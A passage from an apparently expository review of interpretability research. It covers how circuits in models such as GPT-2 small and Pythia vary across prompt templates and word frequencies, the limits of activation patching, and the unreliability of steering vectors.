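The grouping also depends on what counts as a part of the model. When Franco and colleagues described each circuit only by its heads and MLP blocks, circuits from different templates looked more alike and the groups were less distinct. Including the edges made the groups more distinct, and adding the channels increased the separation further. Different templates therefore seem to use many of the same heads, but with different connections and signals between them. This fits Li and Subramani's results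 for large and small units.

### One circuit to represent a family

To compare families, Franco and colleagues represent each one by the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others in its cluster. The model used this circuit on an actual prompt, so all its edges occurred together. An average over the cluster, or a circuit assembled from the family's most common edges, could combine edges that never occur together.

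But when a cluster is loose, even its most central circuit can be far from most of the others. In GPT-2 small, circuits for prompts with the same name order are nearly as far apart as circuits in general, so a representative circuit is more like a worked example than a summary of 1,500 prompts. It would help to report the representative's average overlap with the other circuits in its family and its faithfulness on their prompts.

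The two representative circuits for GPT-2 small share many signals. They differ mainly at L9H9, one of the Name Mover Heads, which receives very different signals in the two circuits, though at the same token. In the BABA circuit, where the right name comes second, four heads mark that name with a signal that a language model labelled as the second item in a parallel pair. The ABBA circuit uses more general signals about parallel structure. Franco and colleagues call such labels suggestive, not conclusive.

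This comparison changes more than the name order. The ABBA representative is about Justin and Daniel working at a house, while the BABA one is about Jack and Kelly going to a garden, and the two sentences also differ in their openings and punctuation. Tracing many sentences, each with its first two names in both orders, would isolate the effect of name order. The 3,000 prompts are close to the dataset needed for this test because they include both orders of every wording.

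Franco and colleagues also tested translation, a more drastic change of wording, by tracing IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese in the multilingual model mGPT. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language, so swapping two names separated them more than translating the sentence did. Languages with more similar syntax had more similar circuits (the correlation between syntactic distance and circuit distance was 0.83), but four languages give only six pairs to compare.

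### Two groups of agreement prompts

Wu and colleagues found a sharper division when they scored edges with CEAP, their alternative to EAP-IG, and extracted one circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task. The prompts for subject-verb agreement came from 15 sentence shapes, each with a singular and a plural version. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for these prompts formed two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them.

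One likely reason is the position of the noun that determines the verb. In six of the 15 shapes, this noun is the last word of the prompt, as in "The teachers the parents", which could continue with "know". The model predicts the verb from that position, where the information that the noun is plural is already available. In the other nine shapes, as in "The senators like to watch television shows and", attention heads have to carry that information from earlier words. If this is what separates the groups, they differ in more than phrasing, because the nine shapes require an extra step.

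Different templates don't always produce distinct groups of circuits. For the Greater-Than task, Wu and colleagues treated each tens digit of the starting year as a separate template. The circuits for the digits 1 to 9 formed a continuum, so any boundary between groups would be arbitrary.

Wu and colleagues then tested whether training a model with most of its weights fixed at zero would merge the circuits for different templates. Earlier research had found that this kind of training gives smaller task circuits, which might be because the model has too few nonzero weights for a separate circuit per template. They used small code models and two tasks: closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and telling "else" from "elif" in Python. The table shows the average overlap between circuits from different templates when each circuit contains about 5.2% of the edges.

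| Model | Quotation marks | else/elif |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.369 | 0.393 |
| Sparse, 14.8 million nonzero weights | 0.306 | 0.363 |
| Sparse, 3.7 million | 0.312 | 0.392 |
| Sparse, 0.9 million | 0.342 | 0.450 |
| Sparse, 3.7 million, with sparse activations too | 0.257 | 0.329 |

The fairest comparison is between the dense model and the sparse model with 3.7 million nonzero weights, because they predict text about equally well. The sparse model has less overlap than the dense one on the first task and the same overlap on the second. Among the sparse models, overlap rises as the number of nonzero weights falls. But the overlap between circuits for the two different tasks rises too, so the sparser models may just be reusing their remaining connections across tasks.

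The code models have different circuits for different templates, but these circuits share many edges. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.312 have almost half of their edges in common, whereas two random circuits that each contain 5.2% of the model's edges would have an overlap of about 0.03.

### A circuit that fails on another prompt

If circuits differ between templates, an intervention designed on one prompt may not work on another. In an example from GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues swapped the circuits of the senators prompt and the parents prompt. The counterfactuals replace "senators like" with "senator likes", and "parents" with "parent". (The paper's table lists the singular version of the second prompt as the clean one, but the text describes a change towards the plural.) The scores are the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular verbs.

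| What runs on the prompt | Senators | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.353 | 0.120 |
| The prompt's own circuit | 0.336 | 0.072 |
| The other prompt's circuit | 0.257 | −0.224 |

The circuits have 712 and 754 edges and share 164, an intersection over union of 0.126. The parents circuit works fairly well on the senators prompt. The senators circuit fails on the parents prompt, where the model prefers singular verbs. Wu and colleagues conclude that the senators circuit pushed the model opposite to the intended direction.

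The figures don't quite establish this. The edges outside the circuit keep their counterfactual values, which should favour singular verbs, so a circuit that did nothing would also give a negative score. The paper's account of this case doesn't give the score for the counterfactual alone. If that score is −0.10, the borrowed circuit pushed the wrong way, but if it is −0.30, the circuit pushed slightly the right way. The example does show that a circuit can work on its own prompt and fail on another for the same task. It doesn't show how often this happens, because it is only one of the 499,500 pairs that 1,000 prompts can form.

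### Do unlimited wordings mean unlimited circuits?

The two papers draw different conclusions from similar results. Franco and colleagues aim to explain families of prompts, using a representative circuit for each. Wu and colleagues argue that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because any task has an effectively unlimited number of templates and different templates activate different circuits. They add that nobody can then predict how steering a task circuit will affect prompts with unseen templates.

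They also see the variety as a flaw in the models. People can solve IOI with one procedure: find the names, drop the repeated one and output the other. A model with a separate circuit for each template has redundant procedures, which makes it less intelligent if intelligence is a form of compression. But having two circuits isn't always wasteful. If the plural noun is already at the final position, a circuit that reads it there doesn't need to fetch it from elsewhere.

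It is hard to dispute that tasks in ordinary language have unlimited templates, since one can always add a clause, change the setting or begin with an unrelated sentence. But the argument doesn't apply to tasks with a fixed format, such as the 10,000 sums that Ameisen and colleagues ran.

The evidence that different templates activate different circuits supports only a weaker version of that claim, which is that some do. Rai and colleagues tested this by building 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, the complexity or the subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant and measured its faithfulness on other variants of the same task. A circuit counted as failing to transfer only if its faithfulness fell short of the other variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain. Over three models, they compared 136 pairs:

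| Result | Pairs | Median overlap of the two circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits transfer | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one transfers | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither transfers | 7 | 0.45 |

Variation between templates is common. Two thirds of the pairs lost faithfulness in at least one direction. But in 95% of the pairs, at least one circuit worked on both variants, and when the task was to continue a repeated sequence, the circuits in all nine pairs transferred in both directions. Circuits that transferred both ways had about the same edge overlap as circuits that transferred only one way, so overlap was a poor guide to whether transfer worked in both directions.

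The number of templates would not determine the number of circuit families, even if every template activated a slightly different circuit. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for 15 agreement sentence structures formed two groups, and those for 30 combinations of wording and name order in IOI formed two main branches. The results from Pythia-160M better support Wu and colleagues because the clusters follow the wordings, so new wordings might keep adding clusters.

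Whether a nearly complete list of families is a realistic aim depends on how quickly new ones appear as templates are added. If the first 100 templates give 20 families and the next 100 add only one, it is realistic. If the next 100 add another 18, it probably isn't. Neither paper measures this rate, but a researcher could do so by adding templates in random order and counting the families after each one. A finite model can have only a finite number of circuits, but that limit is too large to help. GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges form 2³²⁴⁹¹ possible subsets, a number with 9,781 digits.

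The argument also needs an assumption about what counts as a comprehensive circuit. The whole model is one, because it reproduces its own behaviour on every template, so the question is whether a much smaller circuit would also work. The senators and parents circuits have little in common, yet together they have only 1,302 edges, or 4% of the model. A few such families could fit into a small combined circuit, but hundreds might need most of the model. A combined circuit would also need its own test of faithfulness, because added edges can interfere with the ones already there.

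None of these objections refutes the warning about steering. If even one unseen template could use a different circuit, success on the tested templates can't guarantee success on the rest, though it can still support a claim about most prompts from a stated set of templates. Wu and colleagues likewise propose judging how much confidence to place in an intervention by how similar the circuits are across templates.

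### Defining a task by its circuit

If tasks as people define them don't match the model's circuits, we could change the definition. Wu and colleagues propose defining a task as the collection of prompts that engage the same circuit. For GPT-2 small, ABBA and BABA prompts might then be two tasks, as might agreement with a nearby noun and agreement with a distant one.

Defining a task by the circuit the model uses risks circularity. Suppose a researcher traces 1,000 prompts, keeps the 600 that use circuit C, and calls them task T. The claim that the model uses C on every input of T is then true by definition. It also can't be used to predict whether the model will use C on a new prompt, because the researcher has to trace that prompt to find out whether it belongs to T. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that there is not yet a principled way to determine which templates use the same circuit.

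Definitions based on mechanisms can still be useful. Doctors classify infections by the organism that causes them, and this isn't circular in practice because the organism predicts which drugs will work. A task defined by its circuit would also need to predict something that played no part in defining it. A researcher could group half of the prompts into families by circuit, describe each family by a property of the text, such as name order, and use that property to assign the remaining prompts to families before tracing them. The prediction would fail if the new circuits didn't match their assigned families, or if an intervention designed for a family failed on its new members. Rai and colleagues similarly group prompts by attribution scores, treat the groups as hypotheses, and test whether the groups' circuits behave differently.

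Deciding when two circuits are the same is harder. In one of the tasks of Rai and colleagues, a prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one box. In Qwen2.5-7B, circuits for neighbouring positions in the list overlapped by 0.60 to 0.76, but those for the first and eighth positions overlapped by only 0.41. If an overlap of at least 0.6 makes two positions the same task, each position is the same task as the next, but the first and eighth are different tasks. No threshold avoids this inconsistency when circuits change gradually, as they also do in Greater-Than.

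The answer would also change with the unit of analysis. If the units are heads and blocks, Boolean logic and IOI would count as one task in the Gemma 2 models, because Li and Subramani found identical circuits for them there. Two IOI prompts might count as separate tasks if the units are neurons. A circuit-based definition of a task therefore has to state the unit, the tracing method and the threshold, because changing any of these could divide the same prompts differently.

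## When the important parts differ, does the computation differ?

Grouping prompts by their circuits is useful only if different circuits reflect different computations, and they may not. If two connections carry the same information, a circuit search may keep one for some prompts and the other for the rest, even though the model processes all the prompts the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem by changing only how common the words in a prompt are, which doesn't change the task.

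### One copying task, 75 circuits

The task is to copy a word. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and should continue with the target. In a shorter version, the model should continue "lamp river stone apple … lamp river stone" with "apple". The counterfactual prompt replaces the second copy of the five words with other random words, so there is nothing to copy.

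In four of the five conditions, all the words in a prompt come from a single frequency band, based on how often each word occurs in the Pythia models' training text. Each of the four bands has 703 words, matched for length across bands. The fifth condition is a control that samples words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. Each condition has three independent datasets, and finding one circuit per dataset in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, gave 75 circuits.

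The search used ACDC, which tests one edge at a time. It replaces the activation the edge carries with its counterfactual value, and permanently removes the edge if this changes the output by less than a set threshold. Ablating any of the resulting circuits reduced accuracy to 0.44% or less. The four larger models copy correctly on at least about 93% of prompts in every band. The smallest does so on only 30–67%, so its results are harder to interpret.

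Most of the variation between circuits has nothing to do with word frequency. In the largest model, only 27% of a typical circuit's edges appear in the circuits for all five conditions. But circuits from different datasets in the same frequency band overlapped only slightly more than circuits from different bands, with an average of 0.385 compared with 0.366. Across the five models, this difference ranged from 0.013 to 0.032. Someone who extracted only one circuit per band would have lacked the same-band comparison and might have concluded from the low overlap that the model has a separate mechanism for rare words.

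### Running every circuit on every band

The first test runs each circuit on the test prompts of all five conditions. On average, circuits were 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points more accurate on their own band than on the others, depending on the model.

This advantage is small but statistically significant in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues estimate that the comparison had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 points. They treat the 15 comparisons for each model as independent, although these come from only three sets of data, so the true chance may be lower. The test can rule out a large average difference between bands but not a small one.

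They attribute the remaining advantage to resample ablation, because the advantage vanished under zero ablation and was no longer significant under mean ablation. This evidence is weak. Zero ablation reduced accuracy to below 0.4% in the three largest models, which left almost nothing to compare. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those models rose to between 5 and 7 points, but the results varied too much for it to be significant.

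In the largest model, circuits transferred better from rare words to common ones than the reverse, which the averages don't show. Circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, while circuits from the common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. The full model also does slightly worse on rare words, but that accounts for less than 3 points of the 20-point gap. The rarer bands' circuits scored 80% and 86% on their own prompts, about 11 points higher on average than the common bands' circuits scored on those prompts.

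Circuit size is a plausible explanation. In this model, the circuits for the rarest band have 2,567 edges on average, compared with 2,024 for the most common band, and they contain most of the smaller circuits' edges. The smaller circuits may lack connections that help on harder inputs. To test this, a researcher could lower ACDC's threshold for common words until the circuits were equally large, then repeat the comparison.

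Circuits with equal accuracy can still get different examples right. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78–93% of examples. But two circuits that are each right 90% of the time would do so on 82% of examples by chance.

### Adding edges to a shared core

The second test starts from the core, which contains the edges found in all five conditions. It adds the edges specific to one band and measures how much they help on that band and on the others. Let K be the core, S_b the edges added for band b, and Acc(C, b′) the accuracy of circuit C on band b′. The gain is

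Δ(b→b′) = Acc(K ∪ S_b, b′) − Acc(K, b′),

and transfer efficiency is

TE(b) = [mean of Δ(b→b′) over all b′ ≠ b] / Δ(b→b).

An efficiency of 1 means the added edges help every band equally, and 0 means they help only their own. In Pythia-410M, the core had an accuracy of 0.514. The added edges raised accuracy by 0.450 on their own band and by 0.434 on the others, so the efficiency was 0.434/0.450, or 96%.

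| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Accuracy of core | Gain on own band | Gain on other bands | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.295 | 0.122 | 0.099 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.618 | 0.304 | 0.282 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.514 | 0.450 | 0.434 | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.417 | 0.513 | 0.485 | 94% |
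| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.124 | 0.756 | 0.733 | 97% |

These efficiencies don't show that edges found in only one band help the others, because the test must have added all of a circuit's edges outside the core, including those that two, three or four conditions share. In every model, the gain on a circuit's own band equals the full circuit's accuracy minus the core's, apart from rounding. In Pythia-410M, for example, this is 0.964 − 0.514 = 0.450. Bayat Makou and colleagues also report that edges found in only one band contribute almost nothing, so those edges alone can't explain the gain.

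If so, the core plus the added edges is the original circuit, and the second test repeats the first on a different scale. The scale matters because efficiency depends on how weak the core is. The smallest and largest models both have an advantage of 2.3 points on a circuit's own band, but efficiency is 81% for the smallest and 97% for the largest, because there was much more accuracy to gain over the largest model's core.

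Removing the rarer edges gives better evidence. A circuit that keeps only the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovers at least 99% of the gap between the core and the full circuit in the four larger models. Edges found in only one condition are also unreliable, since only 1–2% of them appeared in all three datasets for that condition. But an edge found only with common words could still meet the threshold of three, because the two common bands and the control (which samples mostly common words) make three conditions.

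The core's contents also suggest a shared mechanism. Copying of this kind usually needs two steps. One head marks each word with the word before it, and a later induction head uses these marks to find what followed the current word the last time it appeared. In the largest model, the core includes all 25 heads with the attention pattern of an induction head.

### Swapping internal representations

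In the third test, the researchers run the full model, rather than the circuits, on a prompt from one band, but replace the residual stream at the final position with the one from a prompt in another band. The swap succeeds if the model then gives the other prompt's answer. In the four larger models, swaps between bands succeeded at least 94% of the time, and their success rate was within 0.4 percentage points of the rate for swaps within a band.

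This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers made the swaps at whichever layer worked best, which in three of the five models was the last. By then, the residual stream at the final position already contains the answer. Two different mechanisms would pass this test if both wrote the answer there in the same format. Swapping the outputs of individual heads halfway through the computation would be better evidence of how the model reached the answer.

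The model does process rare words differently in one way. If we convert the residual stream into a prediction after each layer, the prediction settles after 78–90% of the layers for rare words and 61–72% for common ones. A circuit can therefore transfer between common and rare words even though the model needs more layers to settle on a prediction for rare ones.

### Could these tests detect two mechanisms?

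Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this by training ten small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on a cue at the start of the prompt, the model must either copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the prompt's last word, or ignore the context and answer from a memorised table. Prompts that differ only in the cue can have different right answers.

Seven models learned both the copying rule and the memorised rule, and six passed a check that the two rules depended on different parts. In one model, ablating the attention heads in the last three layers reduced accuracy on copying from 100% to 0% but left the memorised rule intact. Ablating the MLP blocks in the same layers reduced accuracy on the memorised rule to 20% and left copying at 99%.

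In these six models, circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789, and circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −0.056, so the edges for one rule didn't help with the other. The overlap of 0.366 between frequency bands in Pythia-1.4B isn't much higher than 0.211, but unlike the rule circuits, circuits extracted repeatedly for the same band overlapped hardly more than circuits for different bands.

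The control shows only that the method can detect a complete separation between attention and MLP blocks in a four-layer model. The method might still miss the difference between two mechanisms that share most of their heads. It might also miss the difference between two that use the same edge at different positions, because ACDC keeps or removes each edge at all positions together.

### The same pattern in subject-verb agreement

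A smaller replication used prompts such as "The curtains near the scaffold", which should continue with "are". Both nouns came from the same frequency band, and three bands could be matched for word length. Transfer efficiency was 94% to 99%. Circuits were 0.2 to 1.9 points more accurate on their own band, but the advantage was statistically significant only in Pythia-410M. In that model, though, circuits from different bands overlapped slightly more than circuits from the same band (0.69 against 0.63).

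In this task, the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the common-word circuits transferred better in four of the five models, the reverse of the copying task. This supports the idea that the asymmetry in the copying task came from circuit size rather than from a general difference between rare and common words.

The replication didn't repeat the swaps of internal representations, and word frequency is only one kind of variation. Changing word frequency leaves the rule and the positions of the important words the same, but many other changes of wording alter at least one of them.

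### Scores that include unselected edges

Whether these differences appear depends on how the evaluation treats a selected component's connections outside the circuit. Suppose a head has edges to 100 later components, but the circuit includes only five of those edges. An edge-level evaluation keeps these five and replaces the other 95 with counterfactual values. A source-level evaluation keeps all 100, because the head is the source of at least one selected edge.

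The same circuit can have very different accuracies at the edge level and the source level. In Pythia-1.4B, the core had an accuracy of 12% at the edge level and 97% at the source level. Across the five models, the core's accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher at the source level. In Pythia-70M, the core's source-level accuracy (51%) was even higher than the full circuit's edge-level accuracy (42%), although the core is only part of that circuit.

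Source-level evaluation can support a claim about which heads matter, but not a claim about particular connections between them. Two circuits with the same heads and completely different connections would get the same score, so a transfer test between them would always succeed. Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside their 26, so their score is a test of that set of heads.

### Why one computation can yield several circuits

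The simplest reason the important parts can differ when the computation doesn't is either-or redundancy, in which either of two components is enough. Suppose edges e and f carry the same information, and ACDC drops any edge whose removal has an effect below 0.0010. On one dataset, removing e has an effect of 0.0009, so ACDC drops it. Removing f, the only route left, would then have an effect of 0.2, so ACDC keeps f. On another dataset, removing e has an effect of 0.0011, so ACDC keeps e and then drops f. The two circuits have no edge in common, but the full model uses both edges on both datasets.

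Scores from a second method suggest that, in the copying task, the edges that vary between bands are mostly borderline choices. Bayat Makou and colleagues ranked all the edges with EAP-IG and set a cut-off that kept as many edges as the ACDC circuit has. Of the edges that ACDC found in only one condition, 59–84% ranked below the cut-off, compared with 20–32% of core edges.

Backup heads make the problem worse because their importance changes during the search. A backup that contributes little in the intact model can become essential after the search has removed the head it replaces. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measure this with the interaction between two components A and B,

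I(A, B) = E(A and B together) − E(A) − E(B),

where E is the drop in the logit difference after ablation. Head 2 of layer 10, which contributes more when the Name Mover Heads are gone, has an interaction of 0.26 with that group.

Some heads that look like backups don't take over in this way. Of the IOI circuit's eight Backup Name Mover Heads, four behave much like the Name Mover Heads themselves. For three of those four, the interaction with the Name Mover Heads was at most 0.02 in either direction. These three contribute about the same amount whether or not the Name Mover Heads are working, so a head can't always compensate for another that plays a similar role.

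Heads that work in sequence interact in the opposite direction from backups. The S-Inhibition Heads depend on nine earlier heads that detect the repeated name. All 36 pairs between the two groups had negative interactions, so each head in a pair matters less once the other is removed. If a search removes one head in such a sequence, the others become easier to remove, whereas removing a component or its backup makes the other harder to remove. A small difference between two datasets can therefore change many of the search's later decisions about what to remove.

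Scores for single components can't predict these changes. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of ablating a set equals the sum of the individual effects plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more components. A set of three components has four such terms, and a set of ten has 1,013.

### When several explanations fit

A deeper problem is non-identifiability, which means that the evidence fits several explanations and more data of the same kind wouldn't narrow them down to one. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Maxime Méloux and others trained small networks on Boolean functions and listed every possible circuit. Méloux's team found several circuits that reproduced a network without error, several interpretations of each circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network. The number of valid explanations grew quickly with network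 size.

The choice of experiments can also leave explanations undecided. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, consider two components, A and B, where A feeds into B. Let a and b be their outputs, a₀ the normal value of a, and b = ma + c the value that B computes from A. Any explanation of the model's output can then gain an extra term,

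λ(a − a₀)(b − ma − c),

without changing its prediction for any single patch. If a researcher patches only B, then a = a₀ and the first bracket is zero. If they patch only A, B recalculates its output and the second bracket is zero. The explanations differ only when the researcher sets both outputs.

In real models, the relation between A and B isn't exactly linear, so single patches provide a little evidence about the extra term. Kadu and colleagues compared single and joint patches in 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models. In 171 of those runs, the mean square of the term was more than ten times larger under joint patching than under single patching.

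These results limit what a successful transfer test can show. Suppose a model has two independent routes to the answer, both active on every prompt. One circuit might contain the first route and another the second. They would be different mechanisms, but each would work on all the frequency bands. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that their results are compatible with this. Their evidence that the model doesn't use a different mechanism for rare words is stronger than their evidence for the "one mechanism" in their title.

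### Does a head's effect change when another head changes?

If interactions are common, an effect measured in the intact model may not hold after something else in the model changes. Kadu and colleagues tested this for the connection from S-Inhibition Heads to Name Mover Heads in the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small. They needed four measurements of the logit difference for each pair of heads. The figures below are invented.

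| S-Inhibition Head | Name Mover Head | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Clean output | Clean output | 3.50 |
| Clean output | Replaced output | 3.00 |
| Replaced output | Clean output | 3.40 |
| Replaced output | Replaced output | 2.91 |

Replacing the Name Mover Head's output changes the logit difference by −0.50 in the first two rows and by −0.49 in the last two, a difference of 0.01, or 2%. Ordinary patching doesn't provide the last two rows, because the Name Mover Head then recalculates its output after the S-Inhibition Head has changed.

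On three prompts, the Name Mover Head's effect changed by a median of only 2.62% of its usual size across 31 runs, each averaged over 256 combinations of replacement outputs. In a typical run, the largest change from any single combination was 17.4%.

A preregistered replication used 24 new prompts, three from each of eight templates. The change had to be below 0.10 logits and below 1% of the full range of the Name Mover Head's effect. All eight templates met both criteria. The second criterion is less strict than it sounds. In the first experiment, the full range was about 6.5 times the usual effect, so a change of 1% of the range would be about 6.5% of the usual effect.

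A comparison with early heads with no known role in IOI was inconclusive, because most of their interactions were too small to distinguish reliably from numerical error. The preregistered plan required every criterion to pass, so Kadu and colleagues treat the result as exploratory. Still, the results were consistent across eight templates, which is useful evidence that this property doesn't depend on one sentence.

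The result is consistent with the large interactions Vaidvanathan and colleagues found. S-Inhibition Heads work mainly by changing where later heads attend, and fixing the Name Mover Head's output removes that influence. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues let later heads' outputs change, ablating one S-Inhibition Head (L8H6) halved the effects of both Negative Name Mover Heads, from −1.25 to −0.62 and from −0.83 to −0.41. The two studies suggest that the heads' outputs combine almost additively, but that each head's output depends strongly on the other heads.

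### What would show that IOI prompts use different mechanisms?

Franco and colleagues found that IOI circuits group by name order in GPT-2 small and by wording in Pythia-160M. As Bayat Makou and colleagues point out, that study didn't test whether a circuit from one group works on another group's prompts. The grouping alone therefore doesn't show whether the computation differs. In GPT-2 small, circuits from opposite name orders were about 6% further apart than circuits from the same order. In the copying task, circuits from different frequency bands were 2–8% further apart than circuits from the same band in the four larger models, where the circuits transferred well on average. The studies used different tracing methods, so the comparison is rough.

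Distinct mechanisms are more plausible for name order than for word frequency, because swapping the names changes the position of the right answer, and Franco and colleagues found different signals reaching the same Name Mover Head in their two representative circuits. A transfer test would use several circuits from each group, all of similar size, and compare how three kinds of circuit perform on the same prompts: the group's own circuit, another circuit found on new prompts from that group, and a circuit from the other group.

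| Result of swapping circuits | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both groups' circuits do as well as a new circuit from the right group | The search chose different edges for similar computations |
| Only one group's circuits fail on the other group's prompts | Those circuits are missing parts that the others include |
| Both groups' circuits fail, and each group's extra edges help only that group | The groups use different mechanisms |

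One-way transfer, the middle row, is common. Most of the pairs that Rai and colleagues tested transferred in only one direction, as did Wu and colleagues' senators and parents circuits. These one-way failures are a practical problem for anyone applying a circuit to new prompts, but they are weak evidence of separate mechanisms.

Even if each circuit fails on the other's prompts, the cause could be that the circuits are incomplete, so the strongest evidence for distinct mechanisms would come from ablations in the full model. Removing the edges specific to ABBA prompts should damage performance on ABBA prompts and leave BABA prompts nearly unaffected, and the reverse should hold for edges specific to BABA prompts. The six small models with two rules passed this kind of check before the researchers extracted any circuits. If backups take over, the damage could be small even when the mechanisms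 are distinct, so a researcher would also need to ablate the suspected backups.

Edges may also be too coarse a unit for this test. Franco and colleagues distinguish several channels within each edge, and two circuits could use the same edge to carry different signals. An evaluation that keeps whole edges would preserve both signals, just as a source-level evaluation preserves edges that the search never selected. To test the families that Franco and colleagues found, researchers would have to keep only the traced signals and replace everything else on the same edges.

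## Does a good average hide inputs on which the explanation fails?

Even a test that swaps circuits between groups of prompts compares average scores, so it can miss individual prompts on which a circuit fails. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, three components have the same average effect on a dataset in which 80% of the prompts come from group A and 20% from group B. A positive effect means the component pushes the model toward the right answer.

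| Component | Effect in group A | Effect in group B | Average with 80% from A | Average with 20% from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| R | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.40 | −0.20 |

Component Q does nothing on a fifth of the prompts in this dataset, and R makes the right answer less likely on the same fifth. A significance test wouldn't reveal either problem, because with enough prompts all three averages are clearly above zero.

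A short forum post, *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, argues that a positive average effect can generally hide inputs on which a hypothesis fails. If an intervention has the predicted effect on a dataset, and prompts on which it has no effect are added, the average over the combined dataset is still positive. The usual analysis therefore supports the hypothesis for the whole dataset, including the added prompts.

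The post's first example is a sparse autoencoder feature, trained on attention outputs, that seemed important for IOI as a whole. Its activations showed that it was involved only in BABA prompts. Checking activations takes little compute and can replace patching on some prompts, because patching a feature that is inactive on both the clean and the counterfactual prompt has no effect. In the discussion below the post, the author guesses that name order explains little of the variation for the circuit as a whole, but hasn't tested this rigorously.

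### Steering vectors that work backwards

The second example concerns steering vectors, which are fixed vectors that researchers add to the residual stream to make a behaviour more likely. On a dataset of questions about gun rights, the average answer moved smoothly in the intended direction as the vector got stronger, but a significant fraction of individual answers moved the other way.

The underlying study is *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, by Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024). They tested Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 datasets of two-option questions, mostly about a model's opinions and personality. To make a vector, they ran the model on each question twice, once with the answer that matches the behaviour and once with the other answer. They subtracted the second activation from the first and averaged the differences over the questions.

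On new questions, they added the vector multiplied by seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured the logit of the matching answer minus the logit of the other. A question's steerability is the slope of this difference against strength. A slope of 0.6 means adding the vector at strength 1 raises the difference by about 0.6.

In several datasets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope. Tan and colleagues call these questions anti-steerable. Some datasets with low typical steerability had two clusters of slopes, one of which was sometimes below zero.

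The answer format was one effect modifier. Many vectors worked better for A than B, or for Yes than No, or the reverse, even though the researchers had balanced how often each option was the matching answer. This difference explained much of the variance in some datasets and little in others. The forum post recommends this kind of analysis when there is a prior reason to suspect a factor, because testing many factors until one fits is likely to turn up chance patterns.

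Follow-up work found that the same problem remained with better training prompts. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) built vectors from seven types of prompt, some with added instructions or examples, and tested them on 36 datasets from the same collection. All seven types had a positive average effect, but about a third of the answers moved the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. A longer account, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), reports that the share was between 9.5% and 22.5% even in the six most steerable datasets.

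These shares include any negative change, however small. If a vector's effects are normally distributed and a third of them are negative, their standard deviation is about 2.3 times their mean.

Which questions fail also depends on the vector. Braun found that mostly the same datasets were easy to steer with vectors from different prompt types, but which questions were easy to steer varied much more. For some pairs of vectors, ease of steering was negatively correlated across questions. A vector may therefore work on a question that another vector for the same behaviour moves the wrong way.

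One reason for the failures is that the steering vector is itself an average of the differences for individual questions, which partly cancel if they point in different directions. Braun divided the average length of the individual differences by the length of the steering vector, which gives 1 if they all point the same way. The ratio was about 2 for the most steerable datasets and more than 4 for the least steerable. If the differences are equally long, a ratio of 4 means that their average cosine similarity with the steering vector is 0.25, where 1 is the same direction and 0 is a right angle.

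More recent work has moved from two-option questions to open-ended text. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million steered responses from three small models, covering 150 concepts (such as using emojis or sounding like a caring peer) and 50 prompts. A language model judged whether each response answered the prompt coherently and showed the concept. Between 11% and 23% of responses did both, depending on the model and steering method. These figures include steering strengths that were too weak or too strong, but the success rate stayed low at every strength. Outcomes varied a lot between concepts and less between prompts.

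Fan and colleagues could partly predict the failures by training a classifier on how steering changed the model's activations over the first few generated words. The classifier distinguished between too little steering, successful steering and too much steering. On concepts it hadn't seen, it scored about 0.7 out of 1 on macro-F1, which averages accuracy scores for the three outcomes. A user could therefore adjust the steering strength for each input instead of using the one that works best on average. Results also vary between models. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models in *Steering off Course* and found no improvement in many of them.

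### The worst prompts for a circuit

Two 2024 papers raised the same concern about circuits. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the prompts on which a circuit's predictions differ most from the full model's. They tested the published circuits for IOI, Greater-Than and a docstring task, in which a small model predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation.

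They measured the difference with the KL divergence, which is zero if the circuit gives each word the same probability as the model does. If the model gives one word a probability of 100%, the divergence is −ln q, where q is the probability the circuit gives that word. In that case, a divergence of 0.59 means the circuit gives the word a probability of 55%, and 5.15 means 0.6%.

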